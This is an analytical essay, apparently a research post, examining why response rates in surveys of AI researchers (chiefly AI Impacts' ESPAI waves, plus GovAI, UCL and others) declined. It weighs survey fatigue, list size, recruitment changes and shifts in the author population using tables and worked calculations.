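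| GovAI | 2019 | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML, with or without the 2016 panel | 3,030 or 2,652 | 524 | 17% or 20% | — | — |
| NLP Metasurvey | 2022 | Authors of two or more recent NLP papers | No list; 6,323 in target group | 327 | 5% (coverage) | $10 to charity | — |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 delivered | 2,778 | 15% | $50 | Several |
| GovAI | 2024 | 2022 authors at the same six venues | 9,407 delivered | 582 | 6.2% | $50 | — |
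| UCL | 2024 | Authors on arXiv, 2020 to 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 4,260 analysed | 7.6% or 4.3% | None | Two |
| Citation survey | 2026 | 2026 authors at AAAI | 3,445 | 98 | 2.8% | — | — |

Rates are mostly lower in the later rows. AI researchers may have become less willing to answer surveys over time, but the method also changed, and we can't separate the two effects using the table. The early polls went to a few hundred people, many of whom knew the sender, while the later ones went to thousands of strangers. GovAI's rate fell by more than ten points between 2019 and 2024, a larger drop than ESPAI's, as its survey expanded from two venues to six and its questionnaire grew from 17 minutes to 30.

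Paid surveys did not always have higher response rates than unpaid ones. Counting only finished questionnaires as a share of all emails, UCL's unpaid survey had a rate of 5.3% and GovAI's paid 2024 survey had 4.8%. UCL sent two reminders and GovAI may have sent none, so this is weak evidence against payment raising response rates and better evidence that no single feature of a survey determines its rate.

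The table is fairly good evidence that ESPAI's 15% response rate is high for a survey that emails thousands of AI researchers, though it would be low for a survey of a few hundred colleagues. None of the later surveys in the table comes near it. It is harder to say whether the fall from 21% is peculiar to ESPAI, because no other team has repeated the same questionnaire with the same kind of list.

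## Survey fatigue as an explanation

Survey fatigue would lower response rates for every team that surveys AI researchers, not just AI Impacts. People have become harder to survey in general. The Current Population Survey, which the American government uses to measure unemployment, had a response rate of about 90% in the early 2010s and less than 70% by 2025. In the Pew Research Center's telephone polls, the rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. It is hard to generalise from either trend to scientists who receive a questionnaire by email. Many people no longer pick up the phone when they don't recognise the number, for instance, which has little to do with how many surveys they have answered.

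The evidence from computer science is thinner and shows no clear decline. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), a study of NeurIPS authors, lists the response rates of earlier surveys in the field. The rate was 16% both for a survey at the CHI conference in 2011 and for an anonymous survey at ICML in 2021, but 51% for a survey at EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. The surveys differed too much for this comparison to rule out a decline.

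### More requests, and lower rates in 2024

A better argument for fatigue is that AI researchers now receive many requests. The people invited to the 2022 wave of ESPAI had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. That year the NeurIPS organisers asked authors to estimate their papers' chances of acceptance and to rank their own papers. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, invited a random selection of researchers from the same two conferences to paid interviews about AI. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% replied. Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June, and AI Impacts sent its own invitations in June.

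The requests continued after that. In October 2023 most people on the ESPAI list received up to six emails from AI Impacts within two weeks. In 2024 the UCL team invited nearly 100,000 authors. Smaller teams followed:

- *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities for AI reliability and security, invited 515 researchers from December 2024. After three reminders, 53 had taken part, or about 10%.
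- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) went to 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 10% answered.
- For its 2026 meeting, AAAI attached a questionnaire to every review, whether a person or an AI system had written it. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors, reviewers and the people who supervise them sent in 5,834 responses.

Nobody seems to have counted how many such requests a typical researcher receives, so the increase is an impression based on published surveys. It leaves out unpublished surveys from both earlier and recent years.

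The most striking evidence is from 2024, when GovAI's response rate was 6.2%, compared with 15.0% for ESPAI the previous October. The response rate for the 2024 wave of ESPAI may have been little better than GovAI's. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces the results on AI Impacts' website, gives the number of respondents but no response rate. It also calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is odd because the 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents.

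If the 1,580 respondents in 2024 were 15% of those invited, as in 2023, AI Impacts reached only about 10,500 working addresses. Grace's remark that invitations went to tens of thousands of people suggests it reached many more. With 20,000 working addresses, the response rate would be 7.9%, about half the 2023 rate. This estimate is rough because Grace made the remark in passing and the 1,580 may leave out people who answered only part of the questionnaire. Still, unless AI Impacts reached fewer than about 11,000 addresses, the response rate fell again in 2024, probably by more than in either of the earlier declines.

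Fatigue fits this sequence well. Someone who published regularly at these venues could have received invitations from AI Impacts in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with one from GovAI in between. Changes in payment or reminders could also have lowered the 2024 rates.

### What fatigue predicts

If earlier survey requests make people less willing to answer, people who have received them should respond at a lower rate than people who have not. *Multiple Surveys of Students and Survey Fatigue* (Porter, Whitcomb and Weitzer, 2004) supports this with experiments in which giving students several surveys in one academic year significantly lowered the response to the later ones. Those surveys were months apart, while the 2016 and 2022 waves of ESPAI were six years apart and the 2022 and 2023 waves about fourteen months apart. If closely spaced surveys cause more fatigue, most of the fatigue should have appeared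 in 2023, but the response rate fell by 4.3 points between 2016 and 2022 and by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2023.

The 2023 list also contained too few repeat invitees for the 2022 wave alone to explain the second fall. AI Impacts points out that the move from two venues to six reduced the share of people who might have seen the survey before. At the 2022 response rate of 17.3%, the 18,459 working addresses of 2023 would have produced about 3,190 respondents, 412 more than AI Impacts received. Suppose that people invited for the first time still answered at 17.3%, and that everyone invited in 2022 refused. The smallest number of repeat invitees that could cause the shortfall is then

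412 / 0.173 ≈ 2,380.

That is 56% of the 4,271 people contacted in 2022. All of them would have had to publish again at one of the six venues in the following year, and none could have answered the 2023 survey. If the 2022 count includes bounced emails, the comparison should use all 20,066 emails sent in 2023, and the minimum rises to about 3,990 people, or 93% of those contacted in 2022. Neither figure is believable, especially since researchers who answer once are presumably more likely than others to answer again.

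The same calculation is less decisive for the fall between 2016 and 2022. Survey fatigue could explain the whole fall if about 850 people, a fifth of the 2022 list, were repeat invitees and all of them refused. It could also explain the fall if two fifths of the list had received an earlier invitation, from AI Impacts in 2016 or GovAI in 2019, and only 11% of them responded. Nobody has published how much the lists overlap.

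These limits apply only to fatigue from earlier waves of the same survey. Survey requests from other groups could have lowered the response rate among first-time invitees too, and there is no simple way to bound that effect.

The number of finished questionnaires is awkward for any version of the fatigue explanation. In the journal version of their paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 finished, or 73%. In 2023 it was 2,650 of 2,778, or 95%. As a share of the people contacted, those who finished went up:

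| | 2022 | 2023, all emails | 2023, working addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered anything | 17.3% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| Finished | 12.5% | 13.2% | 14.4% |

The share of researchers who finished the questionnaire rose between 2022 and 2023. The rise is 0.7 points if the 2022 count includes bounced emails, which could be chance, and 1.8 points if it doesn't, which is about three standard errors. Tired researchers might be expected to give up partway through more often, but they did so much less in 2023. Better recruitment that year may have concealed some fatigue, but if finishing the questionnaire is the measure of willingness, there was no decline for fatigue to explain.

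The NeurIPS study gives response rates for authors with different roles at the conference. Among authors invited to oversee reviewing, 21% answered the question about their papers' chances of acceptance, compared with 28.9% of those invited as ordinary reviewers and 29.8% of those with neither role. The most senior group probably receives the most requests, so fatigue could explain its low rate. But senior researchers are also busier, and the study can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of having less time. Ordinary reviewers also get extra requests from the conference, yet they answered almost as often as authors with neither role.

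### The recontacted respondents of 2016

The only published response rate for AI researchers invited to a second survey comes from GovAI's 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 wave and received 84 answers, a rate of 24%. The rate was 17% to 20% among researchers GovAI contacted for the first time. This difference doesn't show that an earlier survey makes people more willing to answer, because all 352 had already answered one such invitation. Measuring fatigue would require comparing their rate with the rate they would have had without it, which depends on how much researchers differ in their willingness to answer.

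Suppose every invited researcher has a personal probability of answering. Call the average of these probabilities *μ* and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, *σ*. People with high probabilities are overrepresented among those who answer the first survey. If nothing changes, the expected response rate of this group to a second survey is

*μ* + *σ*²/*μ*.

In 2016, *μ* was about 21.5%. The table applies the formula to several values of *σ*, all of them hypothetical.

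| Standard deviation of willingness | Expected rate in 2019 without fatigue | Reduction implied by the actual 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 21.5% | None |
| 7 points | 23.8% | None |
| 20 points | 40% | About two fifths |
| 30 points | 63% | About three fifths |

Fatigue isn't needed to explain the observed rate if researchers are all about equally likely to reply and whether they do depends mostly on how busy they are that week. If some people answer most surveys and others answer almost none, the observed rate implies a large loss of responses to fatigue. The second case seems more realistic, since a standard deviation of seven points in researchers' chances of replying would mean that few had more than about a one in three chance.

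A loss of this size could have causes other than fatigue. The 2016 addresses were more than three years old by then, and many belonged to students who would have graduated. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the panel's emails bounced. The invitation also came from a different organisation. People may have felt that they had already done their part, which is close to fatigue but would not put them off surveys in general.

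A full test of survey fatigue would also need the response rate of people who refused in 2016. Some of them published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, so GovAI will have written to them as new contacts, but Zhang and colleagues do not report this group's rate separately. The 24% therefore describes only the more willing fifth of the people AI Impacts invited in 2016.

The recontact was meant to show how the same people's forecasts had changed. After exclusions, Zhang and colleagues could match 49 people to their 2016 answers, 14% of the original respondents. The year by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, probably because 49 people are too few to detect a shift of that size. The forecast was 2058 for the full 2016 sample and 2060 for the researchers newly contacted in 2019, although GovAI used a different definition of HLMI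 for the new group.

The people who dropped out were also more likely to have taken their undergraduate degree in Asia (29%, compared with 14% of the panel's respondents). Researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, which may be part of why the panel's 2016 forecast was four years later than the full sample's. This difference can't explain the move to 2076, because that compares the same people at two dates. But it does suggest that repeated requests can change the mix of people who are left, even though Zhang and colleagues found no significant association between responding and any demographic variable when they considered the variables together.

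AI Impacts gives no response rate for its own 2022 recontact panel. It sent the panel's members slightly longer questionnaires so that they could answer the same questions as before. This was a sensible way to measure changes of opinion, but it gave the most work to the researchers who had already contributed the most to the series, which increased the risk of fatigue.

### The reasons nonrespondents gave

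In 2024 AI Impacts added a link to its invitations that let people quickly explain why they were declining, and twelve did. AI Impacts reports that two of them declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Their concerns were that the survey would help the case for slowing AI progress, and that long-term risks would draw attention away from what one called "systemic problems". The FAQ doesn't list the other ten people's reasons, so it doesn't show how many of them complained about receiving too many surveys.

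Twelve replies would be too few to settle much even with a full list. Two out of twelve is 17%, but if the twelve were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. They are also far from a random sample, since tens of thousands of invitations went out and fewer than one person in a thousand used the link. Someone who is tired of requests is unlikely to respond to another one by explaining why. The most common excuse, lack of time, is also ambiguous. Grace notes that people who say they have no time might have found some if they were more worried about AI. They might equally have found some if it had been the year's first survey instead of its fifth.

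### Comparisons that would isolate fatigue

The most direct test would compare response rates within a single wave between people who had been invited to an earlier survey and people who had not. Both groups would get the same emails, payment and questionnaire in the same weeks, so differences between waves could not affect the result. However, people invited twice are those who publish at leading conferences year after year, so they are probably more senior, and the NeurIPS figures suggest that senior researchers answer less often regardless of earlier surveys.

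In 2022, AI Impacts randomly split the 2021 authors between its own survey, ESPAI, and another team's, presumably to spare researchers two questionnaires in the same summer. Each survey got half, according to Grace and colleagues. The split also created, apparently by accident, a way to test whether an earlier invitation lowers response rates. Some people from each half published again in 2022 and so were invited to the 2023 wave. Because the assignment was random, a lower 2023 response rate among those assigned to ESPAI would be good evidence that an earlier AI Impacts invitation puts people off. It would be weaker evidence of survey fatigue in general, because the other half had probably received a survey too.

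AI Impacts does not name the other survey. It was plausibly run by GovAI, which had surveyed the same conferences in 2019. The AI Impacts page also thanks Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler, who worked on the 2019 survey, but this is weak evidence because the 2022 questionnaire for earlier respondents reused some of GovAI's questions, which would be reason enough to thank them.

GovAI's May 2024 survey allows a second test, because Dreksler and colleagues chose their 10,550 invitees at random. If their full list was about as long as AI Impacts' 20,066 addresses, nearly half the researchers on it were not invited. If the 2024 wave of ESPAI opened after May, AI Impacts could compare the response rates of invited and uninvited researchers who had published again. With 3,000 people in each group and a response rate of around 8%, a difference of 1.4 points would be statistically significant. This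 test would measure the effect of one extra request from someone else, which is closer to what people usually mean by survey fatigue.

Both comparisons need only the old invitation lists, though the second would also need GovAI's cooperation. The AI Impacts FAQ discusses nonresponse at length but doesn't break down response rates by whether researchers had been invited to earlier surveys, and neither organisation appears to have published that breakdown elsewhere.

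## Larger invitation lists and changes in recruitment as an explanation

AI Impacts invited twelve times as many people in 2023 as in 2016, and it argues that surveys with long invitation lists usually have low response rates. Its main evidence is Michael Braun Hamilton's 2003 paper *Online Survey Response Rates and Times*, from which it cites a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 2023 survey's response rate of 15% is good by that standard.

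Grace and colleagues add that scientists often respond to surveys at low rates. Their January 2024 preprint cites a survey of life scientists by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had a 15.7% response rate. The journal version cites a survey of climate scientists instead. One survey is weak support for a claim about scientists in general.

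These points help in judging whether 15% is a low response rate for a survey of this kind. A longer invitation list would explain the fall from 21% only if the people on it were less likely to answer than those invited earlier.

### What Hamilton's figures can support

Hamilton wrote for industry, and a company called Tercent published the paper. ELMO Software's *Tips On How To Increase Your Survey Response Rates*, an advice page for businesses, gives more detail on what must be the same data, since it also covers 199 online surveys with a median response rate of 26%. The surveys took place in the United States and involved 523,790 invitations. Those with fewer than 1,000 recipients had an average response rate of 41%.

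These totals imply that the average survey went to about 2,600 people. At most 26 of the 199 surveys could have gone to more than 20,000 people, and only if the other 173 had fewer than 4,000 invitations combined. The real number was probably only a few. The 10% figure therefore comes either from very few surveys or from a curve that Hamilton fitted mostly to smaller surveys.

The data are also more than twenty years old and mix different kinds of survey. According to another vendor quoted by ELMO Software, response rates are typically 30% to 40% when companies survey their own employees and 10% to 15% when they survey outsiders. This difference alone could produce Hamilton's pattern. Suppose internal surveys always get 35% and external ones 12.5%, regardless of list length. If 80% of the short lists and 10% of the long ones are internal, short lists will average 30.5% and long lists 14.8%.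 ELMO's advice to use a focused, high-quality list, especially when paying for names, suggests that some of the long lists were bought, whereas AI Impacts compiled its own from published papers.

Hamilton's figures don't fit the ESPAI series very well either. The 2016 wave had a fairly short list but a response rate below Hamilton's median, while the 2023 wave was above his expected rate for a list of its length. If list length had the effect implied by his figures, the ESPAI rate should have fallen more than it did. The rate also fell more between 2016 and 2022, when the list grew 2.6-fold, than between 2022 and 2023, when it grew more than fourfold.

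A critic in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Hamilton's median of 26% is a lot higher than the AI Impacts survey's 15% response rate, and that few other large surveys pay their respondents anywhere near $50.

More recent evidence is mixed. CustomerGauge's *Why customers open survey emails — but rarely click* (2026) covers more than five million survey emails that over 50 companies sent to business customers in 2025. The larger senders had less than half the response rate of the smaller ones, so the association with size still held. CustomerGauge, which sells survey software, attributes the gap mainly to what happened after people opened the email, and rules out delivery problems. Among surveys in social science journals, by contrast, the average rate rose from 53% in 2010 to 68% in 2020. That rise is weak evidence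 about researchers' willingness to answer, because journals can reject surveys with low rates. The critic on the forum noted that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%.

### Why size alone cannot lower a rate

Let *μ* be the average probability of answering in some population of researchers. If a survey team invites *n* of them at random, the response rate has

- expected value *μ*
- standard deviation √( *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n* )

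For a given mean response probability *μ*, inviting more people makes the response rate more predictable but doesn't change its expected value. With a *μ* of 15%, the rate's standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points for a list of 1,634 people and 0.3 points for a list of 18,459.

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors and received 738 answers, a response rate of 17.3%. If it had written to both halves, it could have expected about 1,480 answers and the same response rate.

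A longer invitation list may have a small direct effect on the response rate, because someone whose whole laboratory is invited may hear a colleague recommend the survey or complain about it. This could raise the rate as easily as lower it. Otherwise, a longer list can only matter through something that tends to come with it, such as bad addresses, spam filters, less personal emails or invitees with less reason to reply. Invitees with less reason to reply are a plausible factor in 2023, when AI Impacts added four venues, but that explanation concerns who was invited rather than how many.

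### Addresses, spam filters and personal contact

The 15.0% response rate in 2023 counts only working addresses, so the 8% of authors without an address and the 8% of emails that bounced cannot explain it. Addresses that accept email nobody reads, such as the old university account of a student who has graduated, can still lower the rate. The team also searched for addresses outside the 2022 papers, so some emails may have reached a different person with the same name.

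Unseen emails could explain the whole fall from 17.3% to 15.0% only if about 2,400 of the 18,459 delivered emails went unseen, on top of whatever share went unseen in 2022. That is about 1.5 times the 1,607 that bounced. Addresses seem to have been slightly older in 2023, because the team emailed the 2021 authors in June 2022 but the 2022 authors in October 2023, four months later in the cycle. That delay could explain some unread accounts, though probably not 2,400.

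Spam filters would have the same effect, because a filtered email doesn't usually bounce. On 15 October 2023, AI Impacts used Qualtrics, a survey platform, to email invitations to about 18,000 people. Filters are more likely to block a mailing of that size than the small batches it sent in 2022. CustomerGauge's finding about delivery is some evidence against this, but companies writing to their own customers are less likely to look like spammers than a research group writing to strangers.

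The effect of personal contact is harder to assess. ELMO Software cites a 2005 study by Dirk Heerwegh in which addressing people by name raised the response rate by 7.8 percentage points, more than the whole ESPAI decline. But a team can greet 20,000 people by name as easily as 1,000. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to each author individually, invited questions in its advance notice and discussed concerns with those who replied. There is no sign that its emails were more personal in 2022.

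### The 2023 payment pilot

AI Impacts put the 2023 addresses in random order and used the first 2,006 for an experiment on payment. It offered half of this group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and the other half nothing.

| Group | Addresses | Advance notice | Invitation | $50 offered | Reminders | Days open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid pilot | 1,003 | 5 October | 11 October | From the start | Five | 13 |
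| Unpaid pilot | 1,003 | 5 October | 11 October | After the pilot | Five | 13 |
| Everyone else | 18,060 | 10 October | 15 October | From the start | Four | 9 |

Grace and colleagues report that the paid group had "substantially higher" response rates but don't give the two figures. AI Impacts then offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group, so only responses from the first four days show the effect of payment. With about 920 working addresses in each group and rates near 10%, a gap of 2.7 points, or 25 people, would have been statistically significant. The gap was presumably at least that large, but "substantially higher" could also describe a doubling of the rate.

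The missing payment figures make the trend harder to interpret. If AI Impacts offered less money in 2022, or none, then payment raised the 2023 rate, and researchers' willingness to respond fell by more than the published rates suggest. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it has experimented over the years with how much to pay, so it probably paid some participants before 2023.

Larger payments may not help. The critic on the forum suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and offering them $100 each. Even if 30% answered, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 needed to pay 2,778 people $50 each. A smaller random sample would be no less representative, although 1,200 answers would give margins of error about one and a half times as wide as 2,778 would. Someone, evidently Grace, replied that the team had tried $100 "last year" and that it had lowered the response rate if anything.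 The 2023 pilot compared only $50 with nothing, so this trial was probably part of the 2022 wave. The critic found the result hard to believe and asked whether it was statistically significant. In the FAQ, Grace still lists paying some people much more than $50 as an option, which suggests that the trial was too small to be conclusive.

The timing of a payment may matter more than its size. ELMO Software cites a 1992 experiment in which a $5 cheque enclosed with a postal questionnaire worked twice as well as a promise of $50 on completion. AI Impacts also promised $50 rather than paying in advance. Its payment service could not send rewards to everyone, and people in some countries could only choose a donation.

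### Reminders and logos in 2022

In 2022 Grace tested different versions of the invitation on small batches of authors. She varied the logos and affiliations, using combinations of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts, or none of them. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but in no pattern that made sense to her. For instance, Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford with FHI did especially badly.

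Grace says this was not a careful experiment and that she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The batches were also too small to detect modest effects. With 100 people per version and a response rate of 8.5%, two versions would have to differ by about 7.7 points to be significantly different, so a logo that nearly doubled the response rate could go unnoticed. To detect a difference of two points even half the time, Grace would have needed about 1,650 people per version, more than a third of the 2022 list. The trials make it unlikely that any logo had a dramatic effect, but they can't rule out one as large as the fall in the response rate between waves.

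Reminders made a much clearer difference, roughly doubling the rate to about 17%. If everyone had an independent 8.5% chance of responding to each email, two emails would have brought the rate to 16% and five to 36%. The actual rate after several reminders was close to the figure for two emails, so later emails must have worked much less well than the first, as one would expect if the most willing people answer early. One reminder more or less in 2023 would therefore have made little difference.

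### Whether recruitment effort rose or fell

AI Impacts probably put at least as much effort per person, measured in money and emails, into the 2023 survey as into the 2022 one. It also changed the order and flow of the questions, which may partly explain why more people finished.

However, most people had only nine days to respond in 2023, compared with more than seven weeks in both earlier waves. According to ELMO Software's figures, seven in eight responses to an online survey arrive within the first week. If the 2023 wave lost the remaining eighth, a longer deadline would have raised its response rate to about 17.2% of working addresses, almost exactly the 2022 rate. If the 2022 count included bounced emails, though, the extra time would close only a little over half of the gap.

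An eighth is a rough guess, because the figures behind it come from commercial surveys, and about half of the 2022 responses to ESPAI came only after reminders. If people respond mainly to reminders, sending four in nine days would have lost few answers. If they respond when they have a free quarter of an hour, the short deadline could have lost more than an eighth, since anyone who was travelling or had a paper due that week had little chance to take part. The short deadline is still the best explanation in the recruitment record for the fall between 2022 and 2023, and it doesn't require researchers to have become less willing to respond.

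AI Impacts could test this with data it already has. The share of people who answered the first email before any reminder would be a better measure of willingness to respond than the final rate, because deadlines and later emails don't affect it. In 2022 this share was 8% to 9%. For 2023 the team could count the answers received between the invitation on 15 October and the reminder on 17 October, and compare them with those from the first two days in 2022. It could also compare the paid pilot with the main group, which received the same offer and came from the same randomly ordered list. If the two groups had similar final rates, neither the size of the main mailing nor its shorter deadline lowered the response rate much. A higher rate in the pilot would be harder to interpret, since the pilot also had an extra reminder.

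The fall between 2016 and 2022 is harder to attribute to changes in recruitment. The two questionnaires were open for almost the same time, and AI Impacts describes its waves as very similar apart from many minor variations in how it contacted people. A generous payment in 2016 that was later cut could have caused the 4.3-point fall, but nothing in AI Impacts' descriptions of the surveys suggests there was one. The length of the invitation list is also a poor explanation for the apparent drop in 2024. If AI Impacts did write to about 20,000 people again, the list was about as long as in 2023, yet the response rate may have halved.

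## A changed population of authors as an explanation

The response rate in ESPAI could have fallen even if no individual researcher became less willing to answer. Some groups of authors answer surveys less often than others, and the overall rate would fall if those groups made up a growing share of the people who publish at leading conferences. AI Impacts has measured the differences between groups twice, but there is much less evidence on how the mix of authors has changed.

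### How the list of authors grew

AI Impacts contacted 1,634 NIPS and ICML authors in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022, when its list covered only a random half of the authors. A full list would have had about 8,500 people, 5.2 times as many as in 2016. Some of that growth may come from a better search for addresses, since the 2022 team checked the conference papers, other public data and the records of two earlier surveys. But even if the 2016 team had missed half the authors, the number of authors would still have grown 2.6-fold.

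At least four fifths of those 8,500 people had not received the 2016 survey, because the 1,634 who did are 19% of them. This also lowers the limit on how much survey fatigue could have affected the response rate. If all 1,634 had published again in 2021, the random split would have put about 817 of them on the 2022 list. Fatigue from the 2016 survey alone would need about 850 refusals to explain the fall to 17.3%, which is more than that.

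The 2023 list covered six venues. NeurIPS and ICML probably had at least as many reachable authors in 2022 as in 2021, so they would have accounted for at least 43% of the 20,066 addresses. The remaining addresses belonged to people who had published only in ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or JMLR. ICLR covers similar subjects to NeurIPS and ICML, while AAAI and IJCAI cover all of AI, including areas such as planning and logic.

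The published accounts of the 2022 and 2023 waves do not break the invited authors down by country, employer or seniority. The makeup of the 2015 authors can be estimated from the comparison of respondents with nonrespondents by weighting each group by its share of the people invited. About 33% had studied for their first degree in Asia, 24% in Europe and 23% in North America. About 9% were women, and the average author had started a PhD 10.6 years earlier.

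The few later figures show no large shift. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years in 2016 and in their area of AI for five years in 2023. These figures would fit a slightly younger population of researchers, although they describe only the people who answered.

### Who answers less often

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They used public information to work out each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year and type of employer. They then calculated the ratio of each group's response rate to the base rate, the rate for all invited authors. The last column below multiplies these ratios by the overall rate of 15.0%.

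| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the base rate | Implied response rate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | 9.2% |
| Women | 66% | 9.9% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10.4% |
| In Asia | 84% | 12.6% |

These ratios are uncertain. If a quarter of the authors worked in industry, the 95% confidence interval for the 61% would run from just under 50% to just under 80%, so industry researchers almost certainly answered less often. If women were a tenth of authors and people in Asia a third, the intervals for those two groups would reach almost to 100%, so their lower response rates would be only borderline statistically significant. The groups also overlap (a well-known researcher at a large company belongs to two of them), so their effects can't simply be added up.

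The GovAI survey supports the result for industry. Zhang and colleagues' figures for respondents and nonrespondents imply that about 30% of the 2018 authors worked outside academia, compared with only 20% of those who answered. Authors outside academia were therefore about two thirds as likely to answer as the average author. Some companies may discourage staff from answering outside surveys, and a $50 reward presumably matters less to people on industry salaries, but nobody has tested either explanation.

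Grace and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 2016 and described the differences as small. That is fair for region, where no difference was statistically significant, but less fair for the other traits. Women were 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of nonrespondents. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years since starting their PhDs, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for nonrespondents. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was 2% for women, about 1% for citations and less than 0.01% for years since starting a PhD.

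On the scale used in 2023, women in 2016 were about 60% as likely to respond as the average author, so the gap between men and women was already about as wide as it was in 2023. People who had studied in Asia were about 91% as likely to respond in 2016. The 2023 figure is lower, at 84%, but Grace and colleagues may have classified people by where they live instead of where they studied. There is no sign that either group became reluctant enough to lower the overall rate. If the mix of authors matters, it must be because the reluctant groups became a larger share of it.

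The results on seniority count against the idea that newcomers lowered the response rate. In both waves, more cited authors responded less often, and in 2016 so did those who had been in the field longer. GovAI's respondents were also more junior than its nonrespondents. A conference that grows fivefold in six years probably grows mainly by adding junior people, who on this evidence should have raised the response rate. As an illustration with invented shares, if authors with at least 1,000 citations had fallen from 35% to 25% of the list, and the ratio of their response rate to that of other authors had stayed at its 2023 level, a response rate of 17.3% would have risen to about 18.1%.

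Newcomers may still differ in ways that a public profile doesn't record. Someone who contributed one experiment to a paper with a dozen authors may be junior and have few citations, yet feel that a survey of AI experts is meant for other people. AI Impacts could check for this by comparing response rates between authors who had one paper that year and those who had several.

There is no such comparison for the 2022 wave. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked about self-selection. Zach Stein-Perlman, who analysed that wave for AI Impacts, replied that he didn't think the team had data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it. Comparing public profiles, as the team did for the waves before and after, would have partly measured it.

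### Illustration: the venues added in 2023

Suppose that half of the 18,459 working addresses in 2023 belonged to NeurIPS or ICML authors, and that these people were exactly as willing to answer as the 2022 invitees. At 17.3%, they would have sent in about 1,597 of the 2,778 responses. The other half would have sent in 1,181, which is a response rate of 12.8%. In general, if *w* is the share of the list from NeurIPS and ICML, the rate among the added authors must have been

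(15.05% − 17.3% × *w*) / (1 − *w*).

| Share of the list from NeurIPS or ICML | Rate among the added authors |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14.1% |
| 43% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 12.8% |
| 60% | 11.7% |

A rate of 12.8% among the added authors is plausible, since it is only a quarter below the original group's rate. The new venues could therefore account for the entire fall from 2022 to 2023. But the measured traits don't easily explain a gap of that size. People in Asia answered at 12.6%, so if region were the only difference, nearly all the added authors would have had to be in Asia. Most of the gap would have to come from something else, such as people who work on other kinds of AI being less interested in forecasts about machine learning.

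This explanation is less plausible if the 2022 count of 4,271 included bounced emails. Counted the same way, the 2023 response rate is 13.8%, so the added half would have responded at only 10.4%, about three fifths of the original group's rate.

### Illustration: a larger share of authors in industry

Suppose instead that in 2022, 25% of the invited authors worked in industry, 17.3% of invited authors answered, and industry researchers were 61% as likely to answer as the average invited author.

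- Industry researchers answered at 0.61 × 17.3% = 10.6%.
- Everyone else answered at (17.3% − 0.25 × 10.6%) / 0.75 = 19.5%.
- If the industry share rises to 40% and neither group changes its behaviour, the overall rate is 0.4 × 10.6% + 0.6 × 19.5% = 16.0%.

The rate falls by about 1.3 points, or 60% of the actual fall from 2022 to 2023. For any group with share *s* and relative likelihood *k*, in a population with an overall response rate of *R*, an increase of Δ in its share lowers the rate by

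Δ × *R* × (1 − *k*) / (1 − *s*).

The other traits have less effect. If the share of authors who are women rose from 10% to 20%, the response rate would fall by about 0.65 points. If the share of authors in Asia rose from a third to 43%, it would fall by about 0.4 points.

The industry share seems unlikely to have risen by 15 points between the 2021 and 2022 authors. Adding venues could in principle have caused such a rise, but AAAI and IJCAI do not obviously have a larger industry share than NeurIPS.

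The fall from 21.5% to 17.3% took six years, so the mix of employers had more time to change, but the fall is also nearly twice as large. In 2016, 21% of respondents worked in industry. If industry researchers were as reluctant to respond then as in 2023, they made up about 34% of the authors invited. That share would have had to double to about two thirds by 2021 to explain the fall alone. In the GovAI figures, everyone outside academia made up about 30% of the 2018 authors, so there is no sign that the industry share rose in the first half of that period. Growth in industry research could explain about one percentage point of the decline, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

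A changed mix of authors explains the apparent fall in 2024 even less well. If everyone AI Impacts invited that year had worked in industry, the 2023 ratio would give a response rate of 9.2%. That is higher than the 7.9% rate AI Impacts would have had if it reached 20,000 working addresses, and higher than the 6.2% GovAI obtained from the 2022 authors.

### Whether the rate can be worked out by venue

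Response rates for each venue would largely settle why the rate fell in 2023. A rate of about 17% among NeurIPS and ICML authors that year would mean the added venues caused the fall, while a rate of 15%, the same as everyone else's, would mean something changed in the original group or in how the team approached it.

Grace and colleagues do not report response rates by venue, and the published data are not enough to calculate them. The numerators exist, because the team identified the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The denominators are the numbers of working addresses for each venue, which only the invitation list contains. An outsider could estimate them by counting the authors in the 2022 proceedings and assuming that the team found 92% of the addresses at every venue and that 8% of the emails bounced. Calculating the rates would still require AI Impacts to release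 the number of respondents per venue, and a rule for counting people who had published at more than one.

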